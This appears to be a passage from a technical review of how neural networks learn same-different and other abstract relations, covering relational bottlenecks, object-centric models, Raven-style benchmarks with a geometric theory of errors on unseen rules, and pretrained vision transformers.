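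A standard approximation for small steps shows what the outer loop rewards:

L_query(φ) ≈ L_query(θ) − α ∇L_query(θ) · ∇L_support(θ)

The first term is the error that ordinary training reduces. The second lowers the total when the two gradients point in similar directions, that is, when a change that helps on the support images also helps on the query images. This should favor learning whether two shapes match, which always helps with other shapes, over learning the angle of one corner, which rarely does. Gupta and colleagues suggested a similar explanation in words but did not test it.

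| Training | Layers | Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2, 4 or 6 | New images in the ten training styles | About 50%, but the two-layer network reached 99% on scrambled shapes and 80% on lines |
| Meta-training | 2 | New images in the ten training styles | About 50% on most styles |
| Meta-training | 6 | New images in the ten training styles | Almost 100% on every style |
| Meta-training | 6 | A style left out of training | About 95% on seven styles, lower on arrows, lines and scrambled shapes |

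The six-layer network can therefore represent sameness across ten styles, even though it fails after ordinary training. This weakens earlier claims that convolutional networks lack the structure needed to represent sameness. The two-layer network's failure suggests that some depth is still necessary.

The ordinary and meta-trained networks received the same images, but they differed in more than training method because ordinary training used a learning rate ten times that of the outer loop of meta-training. Judging by the episode sizes, each style had only about 10,000 training images, far fewer than Kim and colleagues had used. Ordinary training might have succeeded with more.

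The results on held-out styles are harder to interpret. If this test also used episodes, as the description implies, the network took a gradient step on a few labelled images in the new style before answering. That step could correct a badly placed decision threshold, and the ResNets that Puebla and Bowers tested did not take one. Some held-out styles were also similar to training styles, such as regular and irregular polygons. The ten styles do not appear to include rectangles, straight lines, connected squares or connected circles, which remained difficult for ResNet-50 even after training on many styles.

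### Passing on only similarities

Researchers can also prevent a network from relying on appearance by limiting what its later layers receive. *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction* (Webb, Frankland and colleagues, 2023) defines a relational bottleneck as any mechanism that lets only relations between items pass from perception to later reasoning. The relation is often a dot product between the items' vectors.

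Suppose A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1). The sequence A, B, A gives this matrix of dot products:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Item 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Item 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Two new items, X = (0.6, 0.8) and Y = (−0.8, 0.6), each have a dot product of 1 with themselves, and X · Y = −0.48 + 0.48 = 0, so the sequence X, Y, X gives the same matrix. A layer that receives only these nine numbers must produce the same output for both sequences. This avoids the problem in Marcus's argument, because new items don't activate any of the layer's inputs that were unused in training.

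The matrices match exactly because the different items are orthogonal. If Y were (0, 1), its dot product with X would be 0.8, and the later layers would need to classify 0.8 as "different". Some information about appearance can therefore still reach those layers.

### Three networks with a bottleneck

Webb, Sinha and Cohen (2020), in *Emergent Symbols through Binding in External Memory*, built the bottleneck into the Emergent Symbol Binding Network (ESBN), which receives images one at a time. An encoder turns each image into a vector, which the network stores in a memory beside another vector from a separate recurrent network called the controller.

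When the next image arrives, ESBN compares its vector with the image vectors in memory. It then gives the controller a blend of the controller's own earlier vectors, weighted by similarity, and a confidence value that reflects the strength of each match. The controller never receives the image vectors. In both the sequences A, B, A and X, Y, X, the third item matches the first, so the controller mostly gets back the vector it produced at the first step.

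In the same-different task, only the confidence value can distinguish a match from a mismatch. When the second item arrives, the memory holds only one entry, which receives all the weight whether or not it matches, so the blend is the same in both cases.

Webb, Sinha and Cohen trained ESBN on as few as two of 100 written characters, which form only four ordered pairs, and it was at least 95% correct on the other 98. It did equally well on three harder tasks, such as continuing the pattern ABA with new characters, while a transformer and several other networks failed when training included very few characters.

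The tests with centred objects showed that ESBN matches whole images pixel for pixel. Puebla and Bowers tracked its weights and found that training changed the controller but left the encoder essentially unchanged, so ESBN had not learned to describe shapes independently of their position.

*On Neural Architecture Inductive Biases for Relational Tasks* (Kerg, Mittal and colleagues, 2022) introduces CoRelNet, a simpler version of this design. CoRelNet computes the whole similarity matrix at once and rescales each row to positive numbers that sum to 1, so the first row above becomes 0.42, 0.16, 0.42. Only the rescaled matrix goes to a small perceptron. When the researchers also gave the perceptron the item vectors, accuracy on new items fell.

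The Abstractor applies the same idea to transformers. In ordinary attention, each position receives a weighted average of vectors computed from the items, so the result contains information about their appearance. Altabaa, Webb and colleagues (2023), in *Abstractors and relational cross-attention*, kept the weights but averaged learned vectors that do not depend on the items' appearance. In the simplest version, each learned vector stands for a position. If these vectors are s₁, s₂ and s₃, the first position receives 0.42s₁ + 0.16s₂ + 0.42s₃ for both A, B, A and X, Y, X.

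The Abstractor can also represent an order. It computes two vectors for each item, a query and a key, and compares one item's query with another's key. If item j has rank rⱼ, its query could be (rⱼ, 1), and the key of item k could be (1, −rₖ). Their dot product is rⱼ − rₖ, the same formula that an additive network uses in transitive inference. On an object-sorting task, the Abstractor learned faster than a transformer.

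A bottleneck can also affect how a network represents individual items. The 2024 paper *A Relational Inductive Bias for Dimensional Abstraction in Neural Networks* added one to a plain feedforward network that processed items varying along two dimensions. The resulting network learned faster than a standard one, generalized sooner to values outside the training range, and represented the two dimensions at right angles to each other.

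### What the bottleneck removes

A relational bottleneck is harmful when the answer depends on information it blocks. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" only if two items match and both are red. If all item vectors have length 1, a pair of identical red squares and a pair of identical blue squares produce the same matrix, so no later layer can distinguish the two pairs.

Kerg and colleagues trained networks on shapes made of five squares and tested them on shapes made of six. Chance accuracy is 25% on the colour and shape task, which has four possible answers, and 50% on the others.

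| Task | CoRelNet | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Are two objects the same? | 94.7% | 96.3% |
| Do two rows follow the same pattern? | 97.7% | 50.3% |
| Do the colours match, and do the shapes match? | 47.2% | 89.1% |
| Is the darker object on the left? | 99.2% | 96.0% |

The bottleneck gave a large advantage in comparing patterns but not in judging simple sameness. In the colour and shape task, CoRelNet has only one similarity value for each pair of objects to represent both whether their colours match and whether their shapes match. A single number can in principle represent both, for example if matching colours added 1 and matching shapes added 2. CoRelNet's score is close to the 50% that a network would get by judging one property perfectly and guessing the other, but it may have reached that score in another way.

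CoRelNet's success with darker objects is surprising, because brightness is a property of individual objects and CoRelNet's similarity scores are the same in both directions. It probably succeeds because its similarity matrix includes each item's dot product with itself, which depends on the length of the item's vector, so an encoder could use length to encode brightness. The matrix also compares each object with the blank squares around it, and those squares could serve as a fixed reference.

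The encoder must also learn to ignore irrelevant features. An untrained encoder was enough for CoRelNet on plain images, because random weights already give different images different vectors. But when Kerg and colleagues put a random background colour behind each shape and asked only about the shapes, the untrained encoder did poorly. Even trained encoders often needed a strong penalty on their representations to ignore the colours. The bottleneck cannot filter the colours out, because it passes on every similarity, relevant or not.

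### Splitting an image into objects

ESBN and CoRelNet receive each object separately, but a picture contains several objects. Object-centric models therefore begin by separating them. A common method, slot attention, uses a small set of vectors called slots. For each location in the image, the model divides a fixed amount of attention among the slots, so a larger share for one slot leaves less for the others. The model then updates each slot, giving more weight to the locations where that slot has a larger share. After a few rounds, each slot usually represents one object. The network can learn this without labels by reconstructing the image from its slots.

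In *Systematic Visual Reasoning through Object-Centric Relational Abstraction*, Webb, Mondal and Cohen (2023) combined slot attention with a relational bottleneck. Their model computes a similarity for each pair of slots, adds information about the objects' positions, and passes the result to a transformer. Its official abbreviation is OCRA, but Puebla and Bowers call it OCRAbs because an earlier model has the same abbreviation.

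Puebla and Bowers also trained six object-centric models on SVRT outlines in their study of ResNet-50 on 13 unfamiliar styles. GAMR moves its attention around the image and stores what it finds in a memory, while OCRA takes a series of glimpses. RViT feeds a vision transformer's output back into it, and SA-RN applies a small network to every pair of slots. CLIP-ViT is a vision transformer pretrained on captioned images. The table shows average accuracy on the unfamiliar styles, where guessing gives 50%.

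| Model | Which shape matches a third? | Are two shapes the same? | Do two pairs show the same relation? | Which pair shows the same relation as a third? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAMR | 81.2% | 79.8% | 72.3% | 69.2% |
| OCRA | 86.4% | 75.9% | 60.7% | 55.5% |
| OCRAbs | 83.4% | 73.9% | 65.4% | 62.5% |
| CLIP-ViT | 72.2% | 72.7% | 71.8% | 70.7% |
| RViT | 81.7% | 67.5% | 49.8% | 50.0% |
| SA-RN | 81.7% | 67.2% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
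| ResNet-50 | 65.1% | 68.9% | 66.3% | 62.6% |

All six models beat ResNet-50 at matching a shape, four beat it at judging sameness, and only GAMR and CLIP-ViT beat it at comparing relations. Some of the low scores reflect a failure to learn rather than to generalize. RViT and SA-RN stayed at chance on the last two tasks even when tested in the training style, and OCRA reached only 75.8% and 63.4%.

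Puebla and Bowers measured how strongly each decision depended on each pixel of the image. Most of the object-centric models relied mainly on the objects, while ResNet-50 also used the empty background. Separating objects was therefore not enough to produce a general judgement of sameness. Puebla and Bowers conclude that the models generalize mainly by the objects' surface features.

OCRAbs may fail because its descriptions of the shapes are too coarse, rather than because of how it compares them. Its slot attention was trained on SVRT images and then frozen, so it was never trained on filled shapes. Measuring the similarity between slots in each image style, separately for same and different pairs, would help locate the problem.

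GAMR generalized best after training on more styles, but its accuracy still dropped markedly on the four styles left out of training. The drop was larger for same-different than for matching a shape, and largest for comparing relations.

### Comparing objects bit by bit

Eren, Ezquerro and Özdenizci (2026) make the comparison even more explicit in *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning*. Their model turns each slot into a string of bits by checking its numbers against fixed thresholds. A small look-up table then receives the bits at the same position in two objects' strings. If it outputs 1 for (0, 0) and (1, 1) and 0 otherwise, it detects agreement. An unfamiliar object may have a string that never appeared in training, but matching bits are still either (0, 0) or (1, 1).

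The researchers trained this model, SLOT-DWN, on five of the 100 characters from the ESBN experiments and tested it on the other 95.

| Task | SLOT-DWN | OCRAbs | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are two characters the same? | 98.6% | 88.0% | 66.6% |
| Which pair shows the same relation as a third? | 88.5% | 85.3% | 49.9% |
| Which character completes a set of three? | 84.4% | 86.4% | 50.1% |
| Which character continues a pattern such as ABA? | 91.5% | 92.8% | 54.8% |

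After training on only two characters, SLOT-DWN was 85.3% correct on same-different and OCRAbs was 66.5% correct. These are strong results for so little training, but new characters are an easier test than new drawing styles. OCRAbs scored higher on this test than on the unfamiliar styles that Puebla and Bowers used.

Eren and colleagues argue that the tables encode how two objects differ rather than what the objects are. The design encourages this but does not guarantee it, because a table with two input bits can take 16 forms, and two of these copy a bit from one object. Trained tables could therefore still pass on information about an object's appearance.

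### Building in the comparison or learning it

Networks often fail to learn comparisons that they could represent. Kerg and colleagues replaced the ordinary dot product in CoRelNet and ESBN with a version that applies a different learned matrix to each item. This version can compare items just as the original does if the two matrices become equal, but training did not reach that solution, and accuracy on new items fell. Similarly, when Eren and colleagues used training to select which bits each table received, accuracy at matching relations between pairs fell from 88.5% to 65.9%.

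Tong and Pehlevan's rich perceptrons and the meta-trained convolutional networks show that networks can learn to compare items under other conditions, without a built-in comparison. A network with a built-in comparison can learn from a few examples, provided the researcher knows in advance which relation matters. A symmetric dot product suits sameness, but representing an order requires one that changes when the items are swapped. The Abstractor has the extra freedom to represent an order, but that same freedom harmed CoRelNet's performance on sameness.

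Webb, Frankland and colleagues suggest a graded bottleneck that would let through a controlled amount of non-relational information, since human reasoning also mixes abstract relations with concrete detail. This could help with rules such as "the same and both red", but it would also bring back some of the risk that the network learns what its training items look like, as CoRelNet did when it received the item vectors.

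Models with built-in comparison still have difficulty with several relations at once. Eren and colleagues tested SLOT-DWN on three-by-three grids in which up to three rules governed properties such as size and rotation. On grids of new shapes, its accuracy fell from 83.8% with one rule to 70.4% with three. A larger model that combines slot attention with the Abstractor did better, but its accuracy also fell, from 92.3% to 78.3%.

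## From one relation to many: generalizing to unseen rules

A same-different test with new symbols changes the items but keeps the relation the network trained on, while a test of an unseen rule changes the relation itself. Suppose a network learns to sort rows of three pictures into "constant size", "constant shade" and "increasing number". A new row of equal-sized objects tests new items under a known rule. A row in which only the shape stays constant follows a rule the network has no label for.

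Researchers can still test whether the network groups such rows together by showing it one row and asking which of two other rows follows the same rule. This resembles the animal tests of relations between relations.

### Raven's matrices and familiar rules in the test

Many of these tests descend from Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test that the psychologist John Raven introduced in 1936. A person sees a three-by-three grid of pictures with the last one missing and chooses the picture that completes it, usually from eight options. In one puzzle, the number of shapes might increase steadily down each column.

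*Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks* (Barrett, Hill and colleagues, 2018) introduced Procedurally Generated Matrices (PGM), a dataset of computer-generated puzzles of this kind. It contains 1.2 million puzzles, according to *Computational Models of Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices* (2023). Each puzzle has one to four rules. Each rule is a triple that combines a relation (such as progression or XOR), a type of object (shapes or lines) and an attribute (such as size or colour), and there are 29 possible triples. The dataset has eight ways of splitting the puzzles into training and test sets.

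| Split | What is new in the test |
|---|---|
| Neutral | Only the images |
| Interpolation | Colours or sizes between the trained values |
| Extrapolation | Colours or sizes beyond the trained range |
| Held-out attribute (two splits) | Any rule about the colour of shapes, or about the type of line |
| Held-out triples | 7 of the 29 triples |
| Held-out pairs of triples | 40 of 400 pairs of triples |
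| Held-out pairs of attributes | 4 of 20 pairs of attributes |

Barrett and colleagues designed a relation network for these puzzles, the Wild Relation Network (WReN), which scores each possible answer by comparing every pair of pictures. WReN was good at applying known relations in new combinations but failed when known relations involved unfamiliar entities. It generalized much better when the researchers also trained it to name the relations, objects and attributes in each puzzle.

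The held-out triples come closest to testing unseen rules, but a test puzzle needs only one unseen triple and can contain up to three familiar ones. If a familiar rule about lines eliminates half of the eight answers, a network that guesses among the rest scores 25%, above the 12.5% expected by chance, without using the unseen rule. Scoring single-rule puzzles separately would avoid this problem.

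Another well-known dataset, RAVEN, has four kinds of rule: constant, progression, arithmetic and distribute three (*Pairwise Relations Discriminator for Unsupervised Raven's Progressive Matrices*, 2020). In *Unraveling the Geometry of Visual Relational Reasoning*, Shang, Kreiman and Sompolinsky (2025) object that RAVEN has no split in which the test rules are entirely unseen.

Multiple-choice answers can also contain clues to which one is correct. If a generator makes each wrong answer by changing one feature of the right one, the right answer is the one that most resembles the others. To check for such clues, Barrett and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on the eight answers without the grid. An ordinary four-layer convolutional network trained on the whole puzzle did only marginally better.

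### Forty rules, five of them unseen

Shang and colleagues designed a smaller task, SimplifiedRPM, to avoid mixing familiar and unseen rules. Each trial has a sample row and two choice rows. Each row contains three pictures and follows exactly one rule. The rules use ten relations: constant, four progressions (up or down by one or two), addition, subtraction, AND, OR and XOR. Each relation can apply to any of four attributes (shape, size, shade, and number or position), which gives 40 rules.

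The researchers withheld five rules at random and trained a network to name the other 35, with 10,000 rows per rule. They then discarded the labels and compared the network's internal representations of rows. A trial counted as correct if the sample row's representation was closer to that of a row with the same rule than to that of a row with a different rule. Every row in the test followed a withheld rule, so the network could not rely on recognizing a rule from training. The researchers repeated this for 15 random splits, with 500 trials for each of the 20 ordered pairs of withheld rules in a split.

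An unseen rule in this test is a new pairing of a familiar relation and a familiar attribute. The researchers never withheld the same relation twice in one split, so a network tested on "constant shape" had trained on "constant" with the other three attributes. It had also trained on at least five other relations applied to shape. The training labels did not indicate which rules shared a relation, so the network had to learn any overlap on its own.

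The researchers tested four networks. ResNet-50 processes the whole row as one image, and WReN compares pairs of pictures. The vision transformer (ViT) uses attention between patches of the row. The Scattering Compositional Learner (SCL) was built for Raven's matrices. It turns each picture into a list of features, lines up the three values of each feature across the row, and applies the same small filters to every feature. If one feature encodes number and another encodes size, a filter that detects an increase in number can also detect an increase in size.

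All four networks learned the trained rules and beat chance on the unseen ones. SCL made the fewest errors on unseen rules, followed by ViT, while WReN and ResNet-50 did similarly poorly. SCL's shared filters probably helped, but the networks differ in many other ways, so this comparison does not isolate the filters' effect.

Arithmetic rules show most clearly why networks need a separate test on new rules. On new rows that followed trained rules, all four networks made far fewer errors with arithmetic rules than with logical ones. Yet ResNet-50, WReN and ViT had their highest error rates on unseen arithmetic rules. They had learned addition with the trained attributes but could not reliably apply it to a new attribute.

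### Comparison with people

Shang and colleagues also gave the task to 25 people, using 13 pairs of rules with ten questions each. Each person answered 60 of the 130 questions after three practice trials with explanations. For each pair, the researchers trained ten SCL networks on data that excluded both rules. The average error was 0.270 for people and 0.268 for SCL, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

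Error rates varied widely across the pairs behind these averages. People were wrong 11% to 23% of the time on nine pairs and 43% to 51% of the time on the other four, where the correct rule was always a logical one. The match between people and SCL also depends on which pairs the researchers chose. They left out attributes that people find hard to see, such as slight differences in shade. Including these would probably have raised human error without affecting SCL in the same way.

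Across the 13 pairs, SCL's errors had a rank correlation of 0.62 with human errors and 0.90 with human response times. None of the other networks had a significant positive correlation with either. Human errors were less closely related to human response times than SCL's errors were, with a rank correlation of about 0.49.

Much of the 0.90 correlation could come from one broad difference between the rules. In five pairs the correct rule was a progression or "constant", and people answered these five fastest. A model that only separated these five pairs from the other eight would have a rank correlation of 0.85 with response times. Doing best on this type of rule does not guarantee a high correlation, though, because ViT also did so overall, but its errors on the 13 pairs did not follow response times.

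In the July 2025 revision, Shang and colleagues caution that these correlations do not imply that SCL reasons like people. They also point out that people may have seen similar rules before, while the networks had not.

### Four quantities that determine the error

To explain the errors, Shang and colleagues treat all the representations of rows that follow one rule as a cloud of points, called a rule manifold. They apply a formula that Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky derived for recognizing new kinds of object from a few examples (*Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, 2022).

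Suppose the sample and the correct choice follow rule a, and the wrong choice follows rule b. The error is

error = H(SNRₐ)

where H(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x. A signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 0 gives an error of 50%, and a ratio of 1 gives 16%. With one example of each rule, the main terms of the ratio are

SNRₐ = ½ · (S + R_b²/Rₐ² − 1) / √(1/Dₐ + Oₐ + O_b)

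The numerator follows from average squared distances. Let d be the distance between the centres of the two manifolds, and let Rₐ² and R_b² be the total variance within each. Two rows that follow rule a are 2Rₐ² apart on average, while a row of rule a and a row of rule b are d² + Rₐ² + R_b² apart. The difference is d² + R_b² − Rₐ². Dividing it by Rₐ² gives the expression in brackets. The terms have the following meanings:

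- **Signal, S = d²/Rₐ².** This is the squared distance between the centres relative to the spread of rule a. A larger signal lowers the error.
- **Relative size, R_b²/Rₐ² − 1.** If rule a is more spread out than rule b, this term is negative. A row of rule a can then be closer to the compact cloud of rule b than to another row of its own rule.
- **Dimensionality, Dₐ.** This is roughly the number of directions in which rule a varies. If it varies equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, Dₐ is 10. Distances between random points fluctuate less when the variation covers many directions, so a higher Dₐ lowers the error.
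- **Overlaps, Oₐ and O_b.** These measure how much each rule varies along the line between the two centres. Variation along this line makes the rules harder to tell apart.

The next table uses invented numbers and changes one quantity at a time.

| Change | S | R_b²/Rₐ² | Dₐ | Each overlap | SNR | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.4 | 1 | 25 | 0.01 | 0.82 | 21% |
| Centres further apart | 0.6 | 1 | 25 | 0.01 | 1.22 | 11% |
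| Fewer directions | 0.4 | 1 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.58 | 28% |
| More overlap | 0.4 | 1 | 25 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 30% |
| Rule b more compact | 0.4 | 0.5 | 25 | 0.01 | −0.20 | 58% |

Shang and colleagues' printed equation has three mistakes. It leaves out the factor of ½, multiplies the two sizes instead of dividing them, and includes the overlap with rule a twice instead of the overlap with each rule once. Their text describes the size and overlap terms correctly. Sorscher and colleagues print the version above, and Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024) repeat it in *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*.

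All these papers also define R² as the mean of the squared radii, where each radius is the spread along one direction. But their formula for dimensionality, (R²)² divided by the sum of the fourth powers of the radii, is correct only if R² is the sum of the squared radii.

The calculated errors closely matched the measured ones in all four networks. This is good evidence that the formula includes the main quantities. However, researchers can't use it to predict how a network will do on a new rule, because they must first pass rows that follow the rule through the trained network and measure the resulting cloud. They can then use the formula to explain why the error is high or low.

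Differences in error between types of rule came mainly from differences in signal. In SCL, progressions had the highest signal and the lowest error. In the other three networks, arithmetic rules had the lowest signal and the highest error, although they varied in relatively many directions.

The formula also helps locate the layers where each network separates the rules. Raw pixels gave an error of 0.475, barely better than guessing. The signal-to-noise ratio rose gradually through the layers of ResNet-50 and ViT. In WReN, it stopped rising once the network had combined the pairs of pictures. In SCL, it rose sharply at the first layer that mixes all the features, then fell slightly at the next.

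### Why unseen rules move into the space of trained ones

Shang and colleagues found that representations of the 35 trained rules lay mostly within a 35-dimensional part of the full space. As training continued, the representations of unseen rules also moved into this smaller space. The researchers call this structured compression.

Training may explain this. The final classifier has 35 outputs, each a weighted sum of the representation, so it can use at most 35 directions. Variation in other directions does not help identify the trained rules, and weight decay tends to shrink it. Rows that follow an unseen rule pass through the same weights, so they also lose variation in those directions.

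Compression can lower or raise the error on unseen rules. Suppose two unseen rules each have a variance of 1 in 100 directions, and the squared distance between their centres is 30. The formula gives an error of 12%. If the network keeps only 35 of these directions and they contain the whole difference between the centres, the signal rises from 0.30 to 0.86 because the spread has shrunk, and the error falls to 6%. If they contain only half of the squared distance, the error rises to 18%. Compression therefore helps with unseen rules that differ in the same ways as the trained ones, but it can erase other differences.

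Shang and colleagues describe this as a general mechanism and report a consistent trade-off between signal and dimensionality. Their correlations support this strongly only for SCL. The table shows average rank correlations over training, starting once the structure of the trained rules had settled.

| Network | Signal and dimensionality | Signal and alignment with the trained rules' space |
|---|---|---|
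| SCL | −0.77 | 0.90 |
| ViT | −0.37 | 0.38 |
| WReN | −0.41 | 0.29 |
| ResNet-50 | −0.12 | 0.01 |

In ResNet-50, the average correlations are indistinguishable from zero, although both are significant in the researchers' combined test. Even in SCL, the correlation does not show that compression caused the signal to rise, because both could change during training for other reasons.

The shared space may also make the formula less accurate. *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* includes another noise term for how much two manifolds vary in the same directions. If compression pushes every rule into the same few directions, this term should grow. The formula without it still fitted the measured errors well, so the omission does not seem to have mattered much in these networks.

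### Training a network to improve the ratio

If the signal-to-noise ratio determines the error, training could aim to raise it directly. Shang and colleagues replaced the usual training objective with

loss = Σ exp(−SNRₐ)

summed over the pairs of trained rules in each batch. They trained SCL with this loss on the same 15 splits. They also tested prototypical loss, an established method that averages several examples of each rule and pulls other examples of the rule towards that average.

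SCL's average error on unseen rules was significantly lower with the signal-to-noise loss (0.162) than with the prototypical loss (0.227). But the signal-to-noise loss was not significantly better than ordinary training to name the rules (p = 0.26).

The new loss changed the representations as intended. They varied in more directions and overlapped less than after ordinary training, and their signal stayed fairly high. With prototypical loss, the representations also varied in many directions, but their signal was the lowest of the three. The improved geometry did not clearly reduce the error, possibly because the higher dimensionality and lower overlap came with a somewhat weaker signal.

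The network may also stop learning from the loss too early. On new rows that followed trained rules, the average ratio reached 9.66. At that ratio, exp(−SNR) is about 0.00006, which leaves almost nothing for training to improve. An error of 0.162 corresponds to a ratio of only about 1. The network had separated the trained rules far more than necessary, and most of that separation did not carry over to the unseen ones.

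### Whether this connects with ranks and comparison weights

The geometric theory gives accuracy as Φ(SNR), which is a function of separation divided by noise, like the formula for comparing noisy ranks in transitive inference, Φ(d/σ). However, Cheng and Lippl could calculate the ranks from the training pairs and the conjunctivity factor before running a network, while Shang and colleagues had to measure the separation afterwards.

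Tong and Pehlevan's parallel and antiparallel weights explain how a network learns to compare two items. In SimplifiedRPM, the researchers make the comparison themselves by measuring distances, so the network only has to supply useful representations. The two theories therefore cover different parts of the problem, and a network that had to choose between the rows itself would need to learn both.

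The idea of additive representations could provide a more direct connection. Each of the 40 rules combines a relation with an attribute. If each part contributed separately to the centre x of a rule's manifold, three trained rules would predict the centre of an unseen one:

x(constant, shape) = x(constant, size) + x(addition, shape) − x(addition, size)

A fully conjunctive network could place "constant shape" anywhere. Measuring how closely each network follows this equation would test whether an additive code explains generalization to unseen rules, as it does for unseen pairs in transitive inference. If SCL succeeds because of its shared filters, it should follow the equation most closely.

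*Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure* gives some theoretical support for this idea. It derives a different formula for generalization across related tasks, one that gives a lower error when a network represents independent variables along uncorrelated directions. Relation and attribute could be two such variables. The Kempner Institute's summary of the work, *How the Brain and AI Reuse Old Knowledge in New Situations*, adds that compressed codes are better early in learning and higher-dimensional codes are better later. The best balance between signal and dimensionality may therefore depend on how much a network has learned.

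SimplifiedRPM tests many relations, but its images contain only seven kinds of geometric shape in shades of grey, placed at nine fixed positions, so the networks do not have to deal with clutter, changing viewpoints or objects that hide one another. Sorscher and colleagues had already tested the formula on photographs, but their networks had to recognize new kinds of object, not relations between objects.

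## Pretrained vision models and realistic images

Most of the networks that struggled with unfamiliar drawing styles had started from random weights or been pretrained on ImageNet photographs. Models pretrained on far more images do better, and some can transfer a comparison learned on drawings to realistic objects.

### Starting weights and training shapes

Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, showed that a standard network can classify objects as the same or different almost perfectly in images that look nothing like its training images. They compared ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. A vision transformer can compare distant patches of an image in its first layer through attention, while a convolutional network can do so only in deeper layers.

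Each network either started with random weights or was pretrained, on ImageNet labels or with CLIP, which learns from 400 million captioned images by matching each image's vector to that of its caption. The researchers then fine-tuned each network on 6,400 images, each with two objects on a white background. Two objects counted as the same only if every pixel matched. There were four sets of objects: closed squiggles like those in SVRT, handwritten characters, shapes with colours and textures, and photographs of real objects.

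The first table gives median accuracy over five runs for networks fine-tuned on squiggles. "Other sets" is the average for the three other kinds of object.

| Starting weights | ResNet-50, new squiggles | ResNet-50, other sets | ViT-B/16, new squiggles | ViT-B/16, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 49.8% | 49.2% | 51.7% | 52.2% |
| ImageNet | 84.8% | 59.9% | 95.4% | 61.3% |
| CLIP | 97.7% | 83.9% | 99.6% | 97.8% |

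ImageNet pretraining helped with new squiggles but hardly with new kinds of object. CLIP's advantage could come from the number or variety of its training images, or from captions with phrases such as "two of", and the experiment does not separate these causes. A simple classifier trained on CLIP's unchanged vectors reached 81.9% on new squiggles but at most 56% on the other sets, so the comparison that transfers to those sets emerged during fine-tuning.

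The training objects mattered as much as the starting weights. The next table shows results for the CLIP vision transformer after fine-tuning on each set of objects.

| Fine-tuned on | Squiggles | Characters | Coloured shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 99.6% | 97.7% | 99.1% | 96.7% |
| Characters | 55.3% | 99.4% | 99.6% | 91.2% |
| Coloured shapes | 50.0% | 55.4% | 100% | 100% |
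| Photographs | 50.0% | 68.0% | 99.8% | 100% |

In the coloured set, "different" objects differed in shape, texture and colour, so a network could solve the training task by comparing colours alone. Squiggles can be compared only by their outlines. To check this explanation, Tartaglini and colleagues tested pairs that matched in some properties but not others. A transformer trained on coloured shapes from random weights answered "same" for 86% of pairs that shared only their colour. The CLIP transformer answered "same" for only 12% of those pairs, but for 89% of pairs that shared colour and texture and differed in shape. The latter figure fell to 2% when it was trained on the same shapes in a uniform grey.

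Removing colour and texture does not fully explain the advantage of training on squiggles. The transformer trained on grey shapes scored only 55.6% on squiggles. The grey set contained 16 distinct shapes, while every squiggle was different, so variety probably mattered too. The advantage also depended on CLIP pretraining. Among networks pretrained on ImageNet, those fine-tuned on squiggles were among the worst at transferring to other sets.

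Comparing pixels in a small region is not enough either. When fine-tuned on squares of random noise, the CLIP transformer scored about 97% on coloured shapes and photographs but 50% on squiggles, which are mostly blank space.

### A loose threshold for sameness

The squiggle-trained transformer does not check for exact identity. Tartaglini and colleagues tested it on the styles Puebla and Bowers had used and measured how often a "same" image scored higher than a "different" one, which does not depend on the network's decision threshold. The transformer was nearly perfect on seven of nine styles, all except lines and arrows. On four harder styles, its performance ranged from chance for connected squares to well above chance for connected circles.

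The CLIP transformer in Puebla and Bowers's own test averaged only 72.7%. They measured accuracy, which depends on the threshold for answering "same", and this probably explains part of the gap. On rectangles, the squiggle-trained transformer answered "same" for nearly every image, even though it gave somewhat higher scores to images with matching rectangles. Different rectangles look more alike than different squiggles do, so a threshold that suits squiggles is too lenient for rectangles.

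The transformer also treats mirror images as the same. When the "different" pairs were photographs of an object and its reflection, accuracy fell from 96.7% to 51.8%. Pretraining often includes flipped copies of images, which may teach a network to ignore the flip. One of the five runs transferred much worse than the others, although the runs differed only in the order of the training images.

### A stage for objects and a stage for comparison

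*Beyond the Doors of Perception* (Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2024) examined how pretrained vision transformers solve same-different tasks. Each image contained two objects, each with one of 16 shapes and one of 16 colours, and the objects counted as the same only if both properties matched. In a harder task, four objects formed two pairs, and the network had to classify whether both pairs showed the same relation. Transformers pretrained with CLIP or with DINOv2, another large-scale method, scored at least 97% on new images in both tasks.

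In the first half of the CLIP transformer's layers, an object's patches attended mostly to each other. Attention to the other object in the pair then peaked at layer 6 in the simple task and layer 5 in the harder one. In the harder task, attention between the two pairs peaked next. Lepori and colleagues call the first stage perceptual and the second relational.

Attention shows only where information could flow, so the researchers also changed the information itself. Suppose an image contains a red circle and a blue circle, and the network answers "different". The researchers located the part of the internal vectors that encodes colour and replaced the blue circle's colour content with that of a red object from another image. If that content controls the comparison, the answer should change to "same", and in early layers it usually did. They could change shape in the same way without affecting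 colour. From layer 5 onwards the swaps no longer worked, which suggests that the network had already used the information or moved it elsewhere.

They then replaced the colour or shape content of both objects with vectors that no real object had produced. The network should answer "same" when the two replacements are identical, whatever they contain. This worked well when the new vector was the sum of two real objects' vectors, less well when it was an average of two, and not at all when it was random. The learned comparison therefore extends beyond the training objects but not to arbitrary inputs. A relational bottleneck has a built-in comparison, the dot product, which can be applied to any vectors.

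The harder task requires the network to represent the relation within each pair before comparing the two relations. Lepori and colleagues found one direction in the network's activity for "same" and another for "different". At layer 5, adding the "different" direction to a matching pair made the network treat the pair as different. Adding the direction for the pair's existing relation changed little. A classifier could still read the relation from later layers, but changing it there no longer affected the answer, so decoding alone would have been misleading about where the network used the relation.

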